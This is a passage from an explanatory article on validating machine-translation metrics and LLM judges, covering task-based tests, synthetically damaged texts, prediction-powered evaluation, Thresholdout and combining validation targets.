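| Majority vote of the best three | 0.251 | 0.168 | 0.248 |

The best metric differs for each task, and the highest single correlation is only 0.262. If successes and failures were equally common and equally easy to predict, a metric with that correlation would get 63% of them right. The version of COMET with further training on expert ratings did worse on all three tasks. Part of the weakness may come from the cut-offs, which Moghe and colleagues chose from only ten ranges of scores. A task model can also succeed despite errors that would bother human readers. The results are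 therefore a good reason not to use these metrics to catch failures in such tasks, but they are weaker evidence about translations that people will read.

In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) extended this approach to errors that spread across sentences. They translated 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and asked native speakers how many people each translation mentioned. A translation that switches from "her" to "his" can make one person look like two. They compared the speakers' accuracy with scores from COMETQE, a metric that needs no reference translation, averaging both over the three languages.

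| Translation model | COMETQE | Correct counts |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 83.4 | 78.4% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 82.8 | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.5 | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7 | 77.6% |

COMETQE ranks EuroLLM first, although EuroLLM's translations led to almost twice as many wrong counts as Gemma's. The test covers only four models and one narrow kind of error, so it doesn't show that Gemma translates better in general.

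Mohammed and colleagues also had AI agents play a version of the strategy game Diplomacy, with machine translation between two groups of players. In 75 games, COMETQE correlated only weakly with how well the players coordinated. Phrases that the translation models added, such as "here is the translation", had a strong negative correlation with COMETQE (−0.93) but almost none with conflicts in the game (0.04). Translating "disarmament" as its opposite barely correlated with COMETQE (0.08) but correlated more with conflicts (0.34). The 75 games came from only 15 combinations of language and translation model, so these figures are less certain than they would be with 75 independent games.

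### Texts damaged by a known amount

Many languages have neither human ratings nor suitable task data. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) proposes having a language model damage reference texts to a chosen level, from 0 (a paraphrase) to 5 (severe fabrication). A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases, so its correlation with the damage level can stand in for its correlation with human ratings.

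To test this substitute, they ranked the same metrics by both correlations and compared the rankings. For question answering in Czech, the best set-up gave a Spearman correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings. For translation from English to Czech, the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.49, depending on the model and prompt that produced the damage.

Agreement between the two rankings reached 0.95 for Czech to Ukrainian, but partly because the standard software for ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, discards Cyrillic letters. Both rankings could easily put the broken metric near the bottom, and an outlier like that raises agreement. Eigler and colleagues attribute the poor English-to-Czech result to the systems being similar in quality and therefore hard to rank. That can't be the whole explanation, because results were no better for English to Icelandic, where they say quality varied more.

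Synthetic damage takes few resources to produce and can reveal that a metric fails to detect changes of meaning. But on MOCHA, an English reading-comprehension data set, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.21 to 0.87 across models and prompts. A developer with no human ratings couldn't tell which model and prompt to trust, so Eigler and colleagues say that new tasks may still need a small pilot set. They also warn of circularity if the same language model damages the texts and is the judge being tested.

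### Human annotation saved

Gao, Sicilia and Shi measure how many human ratings a metric saves when developers use the metric and the ratings together, a method they call prediction-powered evaluation. Most meta-evaluation instead treats a metric as a replacement for human ratings.

Suppose people have rated two systems' translations of L segments, and a metric has scored both systems' translations of those segments and U others. For each segment that people rated, d is the first system's human score minus the second's. For every segment, f is the same difference in metric scores. The calculation has five steps.

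1. Average d over the rated segments. This estimates how much better the first system is, but with few ratings it is noisy.
2. Average f separately over the rated and the unrated segments. A gap between the two averages suggests that the rated segments happened to favour one system.
3. Use that gap to correct the human average:

   estimate = d̄_rated + λ(f̄_unrated − f̄_rated)

4. Choose the λ that makes the estimate least noisy, which is Cov(d, f) / ((1 + L/U) · Var(f)).
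5. Calculate the saving. The correction reduces the variance by a fraction r² · U/(L + U), where r is the correlation between d and f. Variance falls in proportion to the number of ratings, so this is also the fraction of ratings that the metric saves.

Suppose people rate 100 segments out of 1,000 and prefer the first system by 2.0 points. The metric scores it 0.10 higher than the second on the rated segments but only 0.06 higher on the others. With a λ of 10, the corrected estimate is 2.0 + 10 × (0.06 − 0.10), or 1.6 points. If r is 0.4, the saving is 0.16 × 0.9, or 14%, so the 100 ratings give about as much precision as 117 would without the correction.

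For a fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the metric is, as long as the rated segments are a random sample. The metric's two averages then have the same expected value, so the correction is zero on average. In tests on WMT data, Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that 95% intervals based on GEMBA scores alone contained the true human difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA scores with human ratings brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

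The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio compares metrics by averaging r² over all pairs of systems, which gives the saving in ratings when U is much larger than L. The best metric would save 16% of ratings for English to German in 2022, 14% for English to Russian, 9% for Chinese to English and 19% for English to Chinese in 2023. These savings are modest, and the ranking by savings differs from the usual one. For Chinese to English, the MetricX variant with the highest system-level correlation, 0.984, came eighth by savings, at 6.4%.

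This approach reduces the harm from choosing the wrong metric, because a poor metric wastes ratings but doesn't bias the result. The estimate stays unbiased even if engineers train a system to score well on the metric, as long as people rate a random sample of the new outputs. But the approach can't correct a bias in the ratings themselves. Evaluator B from the earlier bias calculation, which shares the annotators' quirk, would save about 86% of ratings, while evaluator A, the better measure of quality, would save 53%.

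The standard significance test can be unreliable on very small samples. In simulations with 20 rated segments, it wrongly found a difference between two equal systems up to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A version that repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random kept this rate close to 5%.

### A holdout that developers can reuse

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, an algorithm that makes a holdout safer to reuse by limiting how much each test reveals. A developer may examine the training data freely but can use the holdout only through the algorithm.

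Suppose the developer asks how often a new prompt agrees with the annotators. Thresholdout calculates the agreement on both the training and holdout data. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training figure, so the developer learns only that the two are close. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout figure with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops returning results when the budget runs out.

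Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, which no classifier could predict correctly more than 50% of the time. They chose 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the labels in the same direction in both the training set and an ordinary holdout, each with 10,000 examples. The resulting classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on that holdout. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

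Thresholdout addresses only chance overfitting. It guarantees that a reported figure will be close to the average over the population from which the holdout was drawn. Like an ordinary holdout, it therefore can't reveal a bias that the annotators share or failures on the new answers that optimization produces.

The formal guarantee also requires about 1.2 million holdout items for 40 prompts, an error of at most 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment, and these worked, but the proof doesn't cover them. The customer-service company with 500 graded answers would find it simpler to test a few finalists once on fresh grades.

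### Three judges and four targets

Suppose the company compares three judges on four targets. The first is its ordinary labels, and the second uses answers from two chatbots of similar quality. For the third, raters say whether an answer would solve the customer's problem instead of whether it is correct. The fourth uses answers that each judge picked as the best of 16. These invented figures show how often each judge orders pairs of answers as people do.

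| | Ordinary labels | Close systems | Second question | Selected outputs | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | **90%** | 62% | 70% | 50% | 68% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 84% | **74%** | **80%** | 58% | **74%** | 58% |
| Judge 3 | 78% | 66% | 70% | **68%** | 70.5% | **66%** |

Judge 1 scores highest on the ordinary labels, Judge 2 on the average across targets, and Judge 3 on the worst case. Which judge has the highest average also depends on how the targets are weighted. Judge 3 has a higher average than Judge 2 if selected outputs count more than 2.4 times as much as each of the other targets, and Judge 1 has a higher average than Judge 2 if ordinary labels count more than five times as much as each of the others.

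Averaging correlations across targets can also leave a shared bias in place. With two groups of annotators whose biases are independent, evaluator B's average correlation of 0.77 still beats evaluator A's 0.73. Adding a third independent group would lower B's average to 0.72 and put A ahead. Comparing each evaluator's lowest correlation instead favours A even with two groups. But the lowest correlation may come from a bad target, so a single careless set of labels could eliminate a good evaluator.

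### Whether a combination is just another target

The main objection to combining targets is that any fixed formula becomes a single target. Developers can tune a judge to raise its average or lowest score, just as they can tune it to match one set of labels. Amrhein and colleagues warned against strong claims based on the ACES-Score alone, but other developers soon used it to compare their own metrics. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) reports that two modified versions of COMET beat the original on this score, although the best metric varied greatly between categories.

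Combining targets makes overfitting harder if the targets have different flaws, which is why the study of alignment agents required its benchmarks to differ. The objection is still correct that combining targets can't prevent overfitting.

One way to address overfitting is to rotate the validation targets. WMT's new texts, languages and rating methods can expose a metric that fits the quirks of earlier rounds. Rotation makes progress harder to measure, though, because a change in a metric's score may come from the new target. A fixed target makes comparison over time easier. The follow-up paper *ACES* (2023) reused the same challenge set in WMT's 2023 round, so it could compare metrics from both years. Some had improved and others had got worse. But the set is public, so developers can also tune to it.

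Organizers can instead withhold some targets from developers. This prevents direct tuning, but every published score still reveals a little about the hidden data. A reusable holdout could slow this. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faults like the unlabelled errors in Span-ACES, so organizers could publish each hidden set when they retire it.

The most convincing reply is to tie the choice to a stated use before seeing the results. If the company will use a judge to pick the best of 16 answers, selected outputs are the relevant target and Judge 3 is the natural choice. If it will compare two similar chatbots without optimizing either against the judge, it should prefer Judge 2. The company would still rely mainly on one target, but that target would closely resemble the intended use. It would have to validate again if the use changed, and the second rater question would still be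 a useful check on the labels.

### What extra targets cost

Spreading a fixed budget over more targets makes each result less precise. With 800 labelled pairs, the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. With 200 pairs on each of four targets, the standard error on each is 3.2 points. The lowest of the four results will also tend to underestimate the judge's true accuracy on its worst target. If the true accuracy is 70% on every target, the lowest result will average about 67%.

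Some targets also need special data or staff. Task-based validation requires a working task model and inputs with known answers in several languages. Mohammed and colleagues had to use native speakers to count people because language models counted inconsistently. Prediction-powered evaluation needs new human ratings for every comparison, and in the four WMT examples above, people would still have to do at least 81% of the rating work even with the best metric.

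Selected outputs need the most annotation of any target in the example, because each judge picks different answers. Testing all forty of the company's prompts on 200 pairs each, with three annotators per pair, would take 24,000 judgements. Testing three finalists would take 1,800. But if the company chose its finalists by their rank on the ordinary labels, it could discard a judge like Judge 3 before testing the quality that makes it useful. A minimum standard, such as 75% agreement on ordinary labels, would keep Judge 3, but probably more than two other judges as well.
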